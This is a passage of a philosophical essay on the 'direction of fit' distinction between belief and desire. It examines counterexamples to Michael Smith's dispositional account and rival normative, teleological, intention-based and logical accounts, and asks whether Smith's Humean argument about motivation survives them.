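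Smith could insist that the driver must have *some* tendency, however faint, to stop believing that the road is dry. Functionalists hold that a mental state has its content because of what it does. On this view, if her perception gave her no tendency to think the road is wet, it is unclear what would make it a perception of water. Sobel and Copp reply only that there seems to be no such tendency in these cases. It would be better to reply that perceptions of that type make people who know nothing about mirages think there is water ahead. This could be enough to give the driver's perception its content, even if it has no influence on what *she* believes. Functionalists can then keep their theory of content, and the driver is still a counterexample to Smith.

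### Two repairs

Sobel and Copp look for an introduced state that would work better in Smith's account. One possibility is a perception that the person takes as evidence that not p. The driver is then no longer a counterexample, because she does not take the apparent puddles as evidence of water. Someone who does take a perception as evidence against p will have some tendency to stop believing p, even if other evidence outweighs it. But taking something as evidence against p means judging that it counts in favour of believing not p, and this judgement is itself a belief.

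The definition would still depend on the notion of belief even if something could be taken as evidence without any judgement. A dog that hears a key in the lock starts to expect its owner, and presumably has no opinions about evidence. But when we say that the dog takes the sound as evidence, we can only mean that the sound tends to change what the dog believes.

The other repair specifies only that the introduced state has the content that not p, and leaves open what kind of state it is. Suppose that beliefs and desires are the only states with content. If a man believes that he will see Paris, he will tend to stop believing it when he comes to believe that he won't, but not when he only comes to want not to. If he *wants* to see Paris, his desire will survive the belief that he hasn't seen it. It may also survive a desire not to see it, since people often knowingly want incompatible things.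 So whenever a state with the opposite content removes a background state, the background state must have been a belief. We can conclude this without saying whether the introduced state was also a belief, so the account isn't circular.

The proposal wrongly counts some intentions as beliefs. If the man intends to visit Paris and then acquires a desire not to, he will have some tendency to give up the intention. His intention therefore passes the test for being a belief, which is enough to defeat the proposal. Sobel and Copp also claim that a desire can pass the test. If the man becomes settled in his contentment at not having seen Paris, his desire to see it will tend to disappear. This example is weaker, because being content not to have seen Paris may partly consist in no longer wanting to see it, rather than causing the desire to disappear.

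### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

Firmly held beliefs, as well as illusions, provide counterexamples. Sobel and Copp describe Fred, who is sure that it will not rain. He sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains just as sure. Nicole is sure that God exists, though she admits that the problem of evil makes it appear otherwise. Jim is sure that two and two make four, and will not let any appearance shake him. If a belief has to be a state that tends to give way to contrary appearances, it seems that none of these people has one, and we might have to say that Fred merely wishes for a dry day.

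These cases are not equally good. Nicole has encountered an argument, and calling its effect on her a perception is a stretch. With Jim, it is hard to imagine what a perception that two and two do not make four would be. If he put two pairs of coins in a row and counted five, he would conclude that he had miscounted. Fred's case is the clearest. He does not think the clouds are an illusion, as the driver does with her puddles. He sees them as they are, and his belief does not change. Law mentions psychiatric patients whose delusions similarly resist correction, and people standing at a height who believe they are about to fall though they can see how solid their support is. The second example is doubtful, since someone may be terrified of falling without believing that she will.

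Desires can also disappear when Smith's definition implies that they should last. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, but she often switches football teams depending on who has been winning. She wants the 49ers to win, but loses this desire once she sees that they are losing. It would be absurd to conclude that she never wanted them to win and only believed that they would. She might really want to be supporting whichever team wins, and that desire is stable. Sobel and Copp reply that even if she does have this desire, she can satisfy it only by forming a desire that some particular team win, and that second desire comes and goes.

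Law's example is adaptive preferences, the desires of people who come to want less because they have less. The economist Amartya Sen reported that women in India typically rated their own health as better than men rated theirs, though from an outside point of view the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women were content with fairly poor health because they knew that health care was harder for them to get. Law infers that their desire for good care went out of existence when they saw that they would not get it.

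People's reports about their health are only indirect evidence of what they want. A woman who calls her health good may have lowered her standard of good health but still wish she could see a doctor. Smith could also reply, as with Ruth's goal, that the women stopped wanting good care because it was out of reach and not merely because they lacked it. This reply works when something that hasn't happened yet could still happen. But if Sue wants the 49ers to win *today's* game, perceiving that they will never win it is the same as perceiving that the content of her desire is false. People regularly give up such desires, often without being irrational.

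### Lottery tickets

Smith allows in a note that some desires require a more complicated account, and suggests looking at how people would bet. Suppose a bride wants fine weather for her wedding. She can't affect the weather, but she might be willing to buy a ticket if there were a lottery with a fine day as its prize, and her willingness would reflect her desire. A referee suggested to Sobel and Copp that this idea might also handle their own examples. Fred would not buy a ticket for a dry day just because he is sure that it will be dry, so we need not say that he merely wishes for one. Sue would perhaps have bought a ticket for a 49ers win while she still supported them, which would show that she did want it.

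Sobel and Copp answer that some things people want cannot be won in a lottery. Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a contest. If the league awarded them the win by lottery, she would not get what she wanted. Similarly, people want promotions that they have earned, and things that they think nobody has the power to give them.

Smith could change the prize to the recovery of an injured player. Sue might buy that ticket because the recovery would make a fair win more likely. But we would already need to know why she cared about the player before we could infer from her purchase that she wanted the 49ers to win. The tickets also test only for desire. If Fred would not buy one, that may show that he isn't wishing, but it does not explain what makes his state of mind a belief.

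### How much "tends to" can excuse

Smith says only that a belief tends to go out of existence, not that it will. Law asks what this means. Smith must mean that every belief is disposed to go out of existence, but that other conditions can prevent it from doing so. Sugar, for example, is soluble in water but will not dissolve if the water is already saturated. Smith cannot mean that most beliefs go out of existence and a few do not, because he is saying what it is to be a belief. If some beliefs lacked the tendency, something else would have to make them beliefs, and we should look for that instead.

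Law does not think this saves the definition. He describes drawing two parallel lines on a board for his students, using a metre-stick to make them the same length. He checks that they also *look* equal. Then he adds the arrowheads that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion, and one line looks longer. He still believes the lines are equal, and he sees no reason to think his belief has even a suppressed tendency to disappear.

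One could keep the comparison with sugar by saying that Law's belief does have the disposition, but that his measurement of the lines blocks it, as saturation blocks dissolving. If he had never measured them, he would presumably have stopped believing that they were equal as soon as the arrowheads made them look unequal. But a chemist can describe saturated water without mentioning solubility, whereas in Law's case a belief blocks the disposition, namely that the lines only look unequal. To state when people give up beliefs that conflict with their perceptions, Smith would have to add "unless the person believes that the perception is misleading", which would bring back the circle he was trying to avoid.

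If Fred's belief has a tendency to give way but his obstinacy blocks it, someone could equally say that every desire has a tendency to give way but the person's persistence blocks it. Smith would need an independent reason to ascribe the hidden tendency to beliefs and not to desires.

### Was Smith offering an analysis?

Lloyd Humberstone argued in 1992 that circularity was not a problem for Smith. An analysis of belief fails if it uses the concept of belief, but Humberstone thought that "clearly no such analysis was being offered". Sobel and Copp disagree with him about what Smith was doing. Smith calls his account a conception of desire, offers it as an answer to the question of what a desire is, and says that desires are states with a certain functional role. This does sound like an attempt to say what desires consist in.

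If Humberstone is right, the introduced state can be a belief that not p, and several of the counterexamples disappear. The driver would stop believing the road was dry if she came to believe it was wet. Fred, Nicole and even Jim would give up their beliefs if they came to believe the opposite. So the circular definition looks much closer to the truth about beliefs than Smith's. It also has some use in the teleological argument, since someone who already knows what beliefs are can still learn something from a claim about how they differ from desires. But it does not help with desires, because Sue stops wanting her team to win when she believes they are losing.

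Smith may be able to avoid the circle and still give an analysis. Functionalists sometimes define several mental states together, by their relations to one another. Smith could describe two kinds of state, X and Y, in this way. An X that p tends to disappear when an X that not p arises. A Y that p tends to endure when an X that not p arises, and disposes the person to bring it about that p. This description does not use the concept of belief or of desire, and beliefs and desires fit it fairly well. But so do intentions and desires, with intentions as X and desires as Y. A woman's intention to stay at home tends to disappear when she forms the intention to go out, while her desire to stay at home may survive and still dispose her to stay. To exclude intentions, we would have to say more about X, for instance that perception typically produces such states and that people draw conclusions from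 them.

Sobel and Copp recommend something like this. They don't object to functionalism as such, and think that beliefs and desires probably differ in many respects, including the inferences people make from them. Smith acknowledges that there are other differences. But the more of these we need to distinguish belief from desire, the less direction of fit contributes. Milliken's *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) argues that philosophers should abandon the metaphor because it misleads them about how complicated the roles of belief and desire are.

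### Functions in place of tendencies

Law observes that in all these counterexamples there seems to be something wrong with the belief, the desire or the perception. Smith's definition cannot capture this, because it describes only what states tend to do. Biologists, however, distinguish between what an organ does and what it is for. A heart that has stopped pumping is still a heart, and pumping is still its function. As Bauer (2007) puts it in *Normativity without Artifice*, if we describe something by its job, we can allow that it does the job more or less well.

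Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, among others, applied this idea to the mind in the 1980s. Polo Camacho and Symons (2021), in *Millikan’s biological explanation of mental representation*, describe her project as explaining the meaning of mental representations by their role in organisms' lives, and grounding this explanation in evolutionary history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who take this approach usually understand a thing's function as what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

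On this view, a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions that satisfy it, whether or not it disposes anyone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire illustrates one advantage of this view with an example from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that she will double-fault if she serves in a certain way, and the belief makes her serve that way. She is then disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, so on a simple dispositional theory she wants to double-fault. On the functional theory she has no such desire, because her belief does not have the function of causing double faults.

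One can treat stubborn beliefs the same way. Suppose the function of beliefs is to match the facts, so that people can act successfully. Fred's conviction that it will stay dry is then still a belief, but one that performs its function badly, like a failing heart. The driver's belief performs its function well, because the road is dry and she continues to believe that it is despite a misleading appearance. This seems to improve on Smith's definition. It does not use an introduced state, so Sobel and Copp's dilemma does not arise, and it returns to the original idea that beliefs have to fit the world rather than another state of mind. Sue's desire is less of a problem too, since it can have the function of getting her team to win even if it is brief and she can do nothing for the team. Many things, such as sperm, have functions that they seldom perform.

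But it is not obvious that natural selection favours true beliefs. An animal that takes every rustle for a predator will nearly always be wrong, but it may live longer than a calmer one. Millikan's theory answers part of this worry. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates the answer with monkeys that respond to one another's calls. On her account, a call's meaning depends on the monkeys that hear it, and the call is true when their response would be appropriate to survival. If the response is to climb a tree, a call made when there is no predator is false, even if it is sensible to call too often. This explains how the call can be false, but it does not show that anything has gone wrong with the monkey that made it. Similarly, if a patient's unshakeable confidence that she will recover helped her ancestors to survive, her belief may be stubborn without malfunctioning. An exact copy of her that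 arose by chance would raise a further difficulty. Nothing in the copy would have been selected for anything, so on this theory it would have no beliefs, even if it talked and behaved just as she does.

The functional account also leaves room for an anti-Humean reply. On this account, Ruth's goal is a state whose function is to get hungry people fed, and the Humean would have to show that her belief that she ought to help could not have a similar function. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry remarks that people who think judgements of goodness can move us may also think that moving us is one of the functions of these judgements. A single organ can have two functions, as the tongue does in tasting and speaking, and Millikan herself thinks that some simple representations both describe how things are and direct what to do.

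## Direction of fit as a difference in norms, intentions or logical role

If we explain belief by what beliefs are for, we are describing what they should do rather than what they tend to do. Some philosophers describe what beliefs should do without appealing to biology, and distinguish belief from desire by the rules of rationality that apply to each. Others distinguish the two by what a person intends, how she regards a proposition, or what she can infer. All of these accounts can explain why Fred, who sees the storm clouds but remains sure that it will not rain, has a belief and not a wish.

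### Rational essences

Nick Zangwill proposed in 1998 that belief and desire each have "a rational essence". Sobel and Copp quote his conditions. A state with the content p is a belief only if "the perceptual experience that p" would rationalise it, or make it reasonable. The state is a desire only if it makes it reasonable, on its own, to intend to bring p about. Seeing that the kitchen window is shut makes it reasonable to believe that it is shut, but not to want it shut. Wanting it shut makes it reasonable to intend to shut it, but believing that it is shut does not.

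This approach is attractive because a standard can apply to someone who falls short of it. Fred's conviction would have been reasonable if the sky had looked dry, so it can count as a belief, and his obstinacy is a fault in how he holds it. Zangwill does not have to show that Fred has a hidden tendency to give up the conviction, which his stubbornness blocks.

Sobel and Copp think that Zangwill inherits Smith's problem with perception. The driver's experience of puddles does not make it reasonable for her to believe that the road is wet, and if the experience has to be one that she accepts, the account is circular again. But Zangwill has a better answer than Smith had. The appearance of water may give anyone some reason to think that the road is wet, and the driver's knowledge of mirages defeats that reason. Similarly, a witness's testimony no longer supports what she says once we learn that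 she was asleep at the time. A defeated reason need not affect what a person is inclined to think, so it does not matter that the driver is not at all inclined to believe in the puddles.

The condition seems harder to apply to beliefs about things that nobody perceives. People believe that there is no largest prime number, for example, without having a perceptual experience that this is so. Zangwill could broaden the condition to include any evidence for p. But evidence for p seems to be whatever supports believing p, and if so he would again be relying on the concept he wants to explain.

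### Truth and satisfaction

Zangwill relates beliefs and desires to other states of mind. A normative account could instead relate them directly to the world, as Platts's slogan does. On such an account, one ought to believe that p only if p, but a desire that p can be proper even when p is not the case. Sobel and Copp object that desires can also fail to match the facts. If it stays dry, the belief that it will rain is false and the desire for rain is unsatisfied. To know that only the belief is at fault, we must already know that beliefs can be true, while desires can only be satisfied. Zangwill remarks that this "just raises the problem of how to distinguish between truth and satisfaction", and direction of fit was meant to explain that distinction.

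This is a good objection to anyone who puts the word "true" into the rule, but the rule can be stated without it. Suppose the window is open, and consider two states whose content is that it is shut. Something is wrong with being in the first state but not with being in the second. To understand this, we need to know what it is for a window to be open and for something to be wrong with a person's state, but not what truth is. We could then use "true" to name the match between the world and states of the first kind. Whether this works depends on whether we can say what sort of wrongness is involved without mentioning truth.

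Sobel and Copp also think normative accounts get the order of explanation backwards. They argue that beliefs and desires must already differ before different rules can apply to them, just as murders are wrong because of some non-moral difference between them and other killings. We can expect beliefs to track the world only because they are able to, and that ability is not a rule.

A defender of the normative account might reply that in chess the rules do explain what a piece is. A piece of carved wood is a bishop only because players have agreed to move it diagonally. But nobody has agreed on rules for belief, and small children have beliefs before they could agree to anything. Something about a child must make the rules apply to her state, presumably something the state does. The normative account therefore looks incomplete rather than false. This gap is awkward for a Humean, because whether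 a belief can move someone to act also depends on what beliefs do.

### Reasons to change the world

Gregory states his normative account in terms of reasons. It relies on a distinction between objective reasons, which depend on the facts, and subjective reasons, which depend on how things look to the person. A man who thinks his glass of petrol is a gin and tonic has a subjective reason to drink it, but no objective reason.

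Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes the clause for desire: what makes a state with the content P a desire is that, if P is false, "the mental state gives you a subjective reason to make P the case". A matching clause for belief would be that, if P is false, you have an objective reason to give up the state. The reason would have to be objective because people usually cannot see anything wrong with their false beliefs.

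Frost's example of a passing desire to kill someone out of curiosity suggests why the reason in the clause for desire should be subjective. No fact counts in favour of the killing, so if desires had to give objective reasons, we would have to deny that this person has a desire. If the reasons are subjective, we need only say that killing would make some sense from her point of view.

The account also has a plausible implication for Quinn's man, who turns on every radio he finds. He is disposed to turn radios on, but if he sees nothing in favor of doing so, his state gives him no subjective reason and is not a desire. The same implication is less plausible for a former smoker who craves a cigarette but sees nothing in favor of smoking one, since most people would say that he wants it badly. Gregory could reply that even the smoker sees relief from the craving as something in favor of smoking.

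The clause combines a fact with a point of view, which leads to an odd result. Suppose a woman wants the window shut and wrongly thinks that it is. Under the clause, her desire gives her a subjective reason to shut the window, since it is open, but she thinks there is nothing to do. It would be more natural to say that her desire gives her a reason to see to it that the window is shut. She can have that reason without knowing that it requires her to do anything.

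According to Frost, an account based on reasons is also circular. If we already understand how reasons for belief differ from reasons for action, we do not need direction of fit to explain the difference. If we do not understand this, using the word "reason" in both clauses will not help. One possible reply is that "reason" can mean the same thing in both clauses, namely something that counts in favour of a change, and that the clauses differ in whether the change is to the state or to the world. This reply seems to work, but it does not explain why the reason is objective in one case and subjective in the other.

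Paar also applies the account to the theory of value. Some philosophers hold that for something to be good is for it to be fitting to desire it. Among them, "buck-passers" explain value in terms of reasons. On their view, to call a holiday good is to say that its other features, such as the quiet, give us reasons to want it. If wanting is also defined by reasons, a single basic notion explains both value and desire, and Paar concludes that the two theories suit each other particularly well. The account would not suit Smith, who explains what we have reason to do by what we would desire under ideal conditions and so cannot also explain desire by reasons.

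### Intentions about one's own states

Lloyd Humberstone, in a 1992 paper called "Direction of Fit", wanted to know where the standard for beliefs and desires comes from. Anscombe had written about mistakes, and mistakes are easiest to understand when somebody intended something else. Humberstone therefore located the standard in the person's own intentions. As Frost reports, he held that believing and wanting each involve a further intention, which he wrote as follows:

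- Belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)
- Desire: Intend(p / Wp)

Here B stands for believing, W for wanting and ¬ for "not", and the stroke means "given that". Someone who believes that the window is shut intends not to believe it, given that it is not shut. Someone who wants the window shut intends that it be shut, given that she wants it. Whatever comes after the stroke stays fixed and whatever comes before it has to adjust, so with belief the state of mind adjusts to the world, and with desire the world adjusts to the state of mind.

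Humberstone considered replacing the intention with a desire or a value judgement, but rejected both. A widower may be much happier because he believes that his wife was faithful to him. He may even think it good that he believes this whether or not it is true, but he is still mistaken if she was unfaithful.

But the widower is also a problem for Humberstone. Even if he would rather not know the truth, and has no intention of giving up the belief if it is false, he surely still believes that his wife was faithful. Humberstone could say that he is then only pretending to himself, but this seems no more plausible than saying that Fred merely wishes for a dry day. Gregory also argues that Humberstone's analysis has a problem similar to the standard one for Smith's.

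Desire raises a parallel difficulty. A man who has given up gambling may want to place a bet but have no intention of doing so. Humberstone granted that "intend" was too strong a word for such cases, but Frost complains that he never supplied the right one. The attitude has to be weaker than an intention, because people can disown their desires, but it cannot be a desire or a value judgement, for the reason just given.

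Frost's main objection is that Humberstone's account is circular. An intention is itself a state that the world has to fit, so Humberstone explains belief's direction of fit in terms of a state with the opposite direction, and explains that opposite direction in terms of itself. The account also seems to face a regress, because if intending something involves a further intention that it come about, that intention should involve another. Frost suggests that Humberstone could avoid the circle by replacing "Intend" with "Standard" and no longer claiming that the standard comes from anything in the person's mind. But Humberstone would then have a normative account like Zangwill's and no answer to his own question about where standards come from.

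Humberstone's account also makes belief look too sophisticated for animals and infants. A dog that expects its owner to come through the door can be wrong about this, but it is hard to credit the dog with an intention about its own beliefs, since it would need the idea of a belief. A defender could reply that animals check things, as the dog may when it goes to the door and sniffs. But the dog seems to be trying to find its owner, which is not an aim about its own state of mind. The remaining option is to say that animals and infants have only something like beliefs. Some philosophers may accept this, but not Smith, who explains the behaviour of cats, magpies and sharks by their desires and means–end beliefs.

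### Regarding something as true

David Velleman distinguishes two ways of regarding a proposition, as true and as to be made true, neither of which requires a person to think about her own mind. The woman who believes that the window is shut regards its being shut as how things are, while the woman who wants it shut regards that as something to bring about.

For Velleman, "to be made true" describes how the woman regards the proposition and is not part of it. Many philosophers have held that to want something is to judge it good. If wanting the window shut were judging that it *ought* to be shut, the want would be a belief, with a longer content than the belief that the window is shut. On Velleman's view, she simply wants the window to be shut, and she need have no opinion about whether this would be good.

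As Frost explains, neither way of regarding a proposition commits a person to anything. Someone who imagines that she is on a beach regards this as true, though not as *really* true, and will not revise what she imagines when she looks out of the window. Someone who wishes that she had never been born may regard this as to be made true, with no tendency to act on it. The account therefore handles some states that caused difficulties for accounts based on tendencies and for those based on rules. It has more trouble with the candidate who hopes that she has passed an examination that has already been marked. Her hope does not seem to present her success as how things are, but it does not present it as something to be brought about either.

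Frost objects that Velleman's account is not really a theory of direction of fit, since nothing in it fits, or has to fit, anything else. Frost is right about the phrase, but Velleman could drop it and keep the distinction. A deeper worry is that we may understand "regarding as to be made true" only because we already know what it is to want something. A similar worry applies to Sobel and Copp's suggestion that to have a belief may be to take a content to be true. If nothing more can be said about the two ways of regarding, Velleman has named the difference between belief and desire more carefully than Searle did without explaining it.

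Velleman also distinguishes belief from fantasy and choice by appealing to a "direction of guidance", on which beliefs are caused by what they represent, whereas choices cause what they represent. Frost objects that a man's belief that he is a failure can help to make him one, and that a belief about tomorrow cannot have been caused by tomorrow. Velleman explains that he means that mental mechanisms regulate beliefs to keep them true. This claim is more plausible, but the contrast is no longer between two opposite directions, because a choice guides what happens in the world, whereas something else in the mind guides a belief.

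### What follows from what

Archer separates direction of fit from openness to correction, since assuming and fantasising share belief's direction of fit but can survive the discovery that their content is false. On Archer's view, false beliefs are open to revision because belief aims at truth, which assuming and fantasising do not. Archer also points out that there is nothing incorrect about a false fantasy, so we cannot define the attitudes with belief's direction of fit as those that are incorrect when their content is false. That definition would work for the assumption that there is a largest prime, which is incorrect even though a mathematician may keep it until her proof is finished.

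According to Archer, the three attitudes have their logic in common. Suppose someone asserts that the office door is shut, and that if it is shut, Professor Smith is away. She can conclude that Professor Smith is away. If she keeps the conditional but replaces the first assertion with an order to shut the door, she cannot draw this conclusion, because the order is consistent with the door's being open. The inferences we can make therefore depend both on the proposition that the assertion and the order share and on the force with which someone puts it forward.

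Archer's two-content account applies the same idea to attitudes. An attitude has a propositional content and a psychological mode, such as believing or desiring, and the two together make up its "psychological content". An attitude has belief's direction of fit if its psychological content is indicative, meaning that the proposition and mode together yield something that can be true or false, and desire's direction of fit if it is imperative. Believing that the door is shut allows a person to infer that Professor Smith is away, but wanting it shut does not.

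Fantasies pass the test for belief's direction of fit. A visitor to a fantasy convention, pretending to be Harry Potter, says that he is Harry Potter and that if he is, Voldemort killed his parents. He concludes that Voldemort killed his parents. He believes neither the first premise nor the conclusion, but the argument is valid in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion must be true if its premises are.

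Orders seem to have a logic too. From "Fight for freedom or acquiesce to authoritarianism" and "Do not acquiesce to authoritarianism", the order "Fight for freedom" seems to follow. Orders are not true or false, so the argument cannot be valid in the ordinary sense. It instead preserves satisfaction, since nobody could obey the first two orders without obeying the third. Philosophers dispute whether this is a kind of validity, and Archer adds that we could characterise desire-like attitudes as the ones for which this dispute arises.

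The objection about truth and satisfaction applies more forcefully here than it did to the normative accounts. The content of a desire that the door be shut can be true or false. Archer says that the desire as a whole, content and mode together, cannot be true or false but only satisfied. But that is the difference we wanted explained. Archer could answer that we can discover the difference by seeing which inferences each attitude allows a person to draw. This is a reasonable way to tell beliefs from desires, and it agrees with Sobel and Copp's own suggestion that inferences help to distinguish them. It does less to explain why wanting the door shut should have the logic of an order.

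### What a theory of direction of fit would have to do

Frost thinks that difficulties like these will affect any account, because of what the phrase "direction of fit" promises. Opposite directions are two ways along the same line. A real theory must therefore find one relation of fitting that holds in both cases. It must also be strictly symmetrical, so that belief and desire differ only in which term comes first. Frost represents the two directions like this:

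- Belief: Ought-to-fit(mind, world)
- Desire: Ought-to-fit(world, mind)

Two terms can be ordered in only two ways, which would explain why nobody has proposed a third direction of fit. The theory must also help us understand what it is for belief to aim at truth, and what part desires or intentions play in intentional action.

Qualifying only one side breaks the symmetry between belief and desire. Platts says that beliefs should fit the world, but he adds "crudely" when he says that the world should fit our desires. Smith gives belief only a tendency to disappear, but gives desire both a tendency to last and a power to prompt action. The switch from objective to subjective reasons would presumably be another such qualification.

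Frost looks for a norm that could apply equally to both sides. It cannot be a moral norm, since some desires are wicked, and it cannot concern what is good for us or for our survival, since a false belief may be good in both ways. The most promising candidate is a bare standard of correctness, on which a belief is correct if it matches the world and what happens is correct if it matches the desire or intention. But Gideon Rosen has questioned whether such standards are norms at all. There is a correct way to play Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata, but a pianist who wants to amuse her friends may have good reason to play it incorrectly. Frost replies that standards of correctness are very thin norms, which need not settle what anybody should do.

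Even this thin norm does not apply equally to both sides. Every belief is correct or incorrect, but Anscombe's man who wants to buy shark tackle in Oxford never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase to be correct or incorrect. Intentions also seem to differ from beliefs in form, because one intends *to do* something and believes *that* something is so. A theorist can restore the symmetry by letting desire-like attitudes take any proposition as their content, including that two and two make four. But such an attitude might have nothing to do with action, which the distinction was partly meant to explain.

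Frost concludes that the idea of direction of fit is hopeless, and he traces the problem to the thought that the *world* ought to do something. Suppose a man can no longer get into last year's jeans and says that they ought to fit him. Unless he means that the manufacturer made them badly, he is being petulant, because jeans cannot notice what he wants and adjust themselves. Only an agent can do that. So on the practical side we assess the agent's own action, which is not something outside the mind that we could contrast with the mind as "the world".

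This seems right about the image, and it counts against anyone who thinks the symmetry itself explains something. It is less clearly a problem for Smith, who can allow that belief and desire are not mirror images, so long as they differ in a way that prevents beliefs from doing what desires do. Frost notes that Smith, in a footnote to *The Moral Problem*, recommends speaking directly about patterns of dispositions because talk of direction of fit is often too loose.

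Milliken thinks everyone should do the same. He argues that the metaphor leads us to look for a single fundamental contrast between belief and desire, which we are unlikely to find. The rival accounts give this some support, since evidence, action and inference all seem relevant to the difference and no account explains it with just one of them. But dropping the metaphor altogether would leave a gap in Smith's argument, because the phrase "a state with which the world must fit" connects his second premise, about having a goal, to his third, about desiring. Without it, he would have to argue directly that whoever has a goal has a desire, and that no belief could take the desire's place.

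### Whether Smith's argument survives

Smith used his own account of direction of fit to argue that Ruth's belief that she ought to help could not have moved her to send money to the famine charity. The table lists what he would still have to show if he adopted one of the other accounts.

| Account | What marks a desire | What Smith would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Zangwill | It makes it reasonable to intend its content | That moral beliefs do not move people to act |
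| Gregory | It gives a subjective reason to make its content the case | That no belief also gives such a reason |
| Humberstone | It involves an intention that its content come about | That a moral belief cannot involve such an intention |
| Velleman | It regards its content as to be made true | That only such states can move people |
| Archer | It has the logic of an order | That only states with this logic can move people |

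Archer's account does not establish Smith's second premise, though it may look the most helpful to him because it separates belief from desire so sharply. On this account, nothing that is true or false as a whole can also have the logic of an order, so the belief that one ought to help is not a desire to help. But this concerns only what can be inferred from Ruth's belief, not whether the belief got her to the bank's website. An anti-Humean can accept the whole account and still deny the premise, by saying that a person can have a goal simply because a belief with indicative content disposes her to act. Velleman's distinction does not establish the premise either, since regarding something as to be made true does not by itself involve any disposition to act.

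On Humberstone's account, the anti-Humean can say that sincerely believing that one ought to help includes intending to help. Humberstone already thinks that ordinary beliefs involve intentions about what to believe, so the proposal that some beliefs also involve intentions about what to do would fit his account.

The normative accounts create a difficulty for the argument even before its third premise. If having a goal means being in a state that the world *ought* to fit, then everyone who acts for a motivating reason must be in such a state, including the curious killer. An appeal to subjective reasons may account for her, but it does not obviously account for Smith's hungry cat, which cannot think of anything as a reason to meow. Stocker's perverse agent is even harder to account for, since he does something because he thinks there is reason *not* to do it.

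Even setting these cases aside, a rule that one should give up false beliefs does not prevent a belief from causing an action, just as the rule that witnesses must tell the truth does not prevent their testimony from sending someone to prison. Ruth ought to give up her belief that she should help if it is false, but she can obey this rule while the belief moves her to send fifty pounds. Gregory's later chapter, *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, uses a normative contrast in this way. It treats the two directions of fit as two roles, and allows one state to play both if they concern different propositions, such as that there is reason to help and that one helps.

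*Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* recommends the normative reading to Humeans, but concedes that accepting it may require them to give up more than they want to. Kantians, who think that reason can move us without a prior desire, can accept it too. A Kantian can agree that Ruth's belief should match the facts and that her goal need not, and still say that she sent the money because she saw that she ought to.

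## Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

If a Kantian can accept an account of belief and desire and still reject Smith's conclusion, that conclusion may depend on something else. Many critics think it depends on his use of the word "desire". Others think he leaves out a step, changes what he means by "direction of fit" partway through, or protects the theory from every possible counterexample. Smith can answer some of these objections better than others.

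### Is the conclusion true by definition?

Platts put a dilemma to the Humeans about the meaning of "desire", and *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a Durham University thesis, has a chapter on it. In the narrow sense, a teacher who marks essays though he would rather not has no desire to mark them, so the Humean theory is false. In the broad sense, he counts as having a desire only because he is marking them intentionally, and the theory seems empty. *Moral Motivation*, an essay on the blog Fake Nous, applies the same thought to people who do what they judge to be right. In the ordinary sense of "desire", a person who wants to do something but refrains because it would be unjust need not be acting on a desire. We could define "desire" to cover whatever moves such people, but then the theory would be no threat to someone who believes in objective moral truths.

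G. F. Schueler's book *Desire* (1995) draws much the same distinction, between pro-attitudes and "desires proper". According to Sinhababu, Schueler and others use this distinction to charge that readers accept the Humean theory because it is obviously true of pro-attitudes, and then suppose they have accepted a more interesting theory about desires proper.

Smith has a fair answer to the charge of triviality. On his dispositional account, the teacher must be in a state that would also lead him to do other things if he thought they would get the essays marked. The claim that no belief is such a state is substantive.

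A review of *Normativity and the Will*, a collection of R. Jay Wallace's essays, is more critical. It says that if "desire" means whatever makes a state goal-directed, the word is just a synonym for "motivation", and every goal-directed state involves a desire by definition. This seems right about the step from goals to desires, but an argument that includes a step true by definition can still reach an interesting conclusion. For Smith's argument to do so, he would have to show that the desire is something in addition to the person's beliefs.

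Thomas Nagel's work suggests that a desire may not be what makes a consideration a reason to act. Suppose a hungry man finds his refrigerator empty and wants to go shopping. Nagel called desires like hunger, which merely come over a person, "unmotivated", and desires like the man's desire to shop, which he has for a reason, "motivated". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes him as saying that the desires a person has in acting are often "motivated exactly as the action is". Suppose Ruth sends money to a famine charity because people are starving. If the fact that they are starving also leads her to want to help, her wanting to help cannot be what makes that fact a reason for her.

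*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* finds Nagel's account of motivated desires ambiguous. In one place he seems to deny that they play a necessary part in causing actions, but shortly afterwards he describes them as something the agent experiences. If Ruth's desire is a real state that her beliefs produced and that then moved her, Smith's theory is true of her. If we attribute a desire to her only because her beliefs moved her, the desire explains nothing, and Smith is wrong to count it as part of what motivated her.

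### The step from goals to desires

In *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, his reply to Pettit, Smith (2004) says that having a goal, like desiring, is a state that aims to have the world fit it, and so must be a disposition of the same sort. This resemblance does not by itself make having a goal a case of desiring. It does if, as Smith thinks, a desire is nothing more than such a disposition, but then he still has to show that a belief could not be or produce one.

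In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, Pettit complained that Smith misses the central issue. Smith can reply that he had defined the Humean theory by what a motivating reason consists of, so anyone who accepts his principle is a Humean, however they think the desire arose. That reply is legitimate, but it makes the argument much less threatening to people like Nagel.

In "How to Argue about Practical Reason" (1990), R. Jay Wallace argued that the real disagreement was about the origin of desires. He formulated the Humean view as a "desire-out, desire-in" principle, which says that if reasoning ends in a new desire, it must have started from another desire. Ruth's desire to send money to a particular charity conforms to the principle if she already wanted people to be fed. An anti-Humean thinks that she could have reasoned her way to wanting people to be fed, too. According to the review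 of *Normativity and the Will*, Wallace held that Smith's argument leaves open the possibility that her beliefs, together with rational principles, fully explain how she came to have this goal. Sinhababu's claim that reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from one is a version of the desire-out, desire-in principle.

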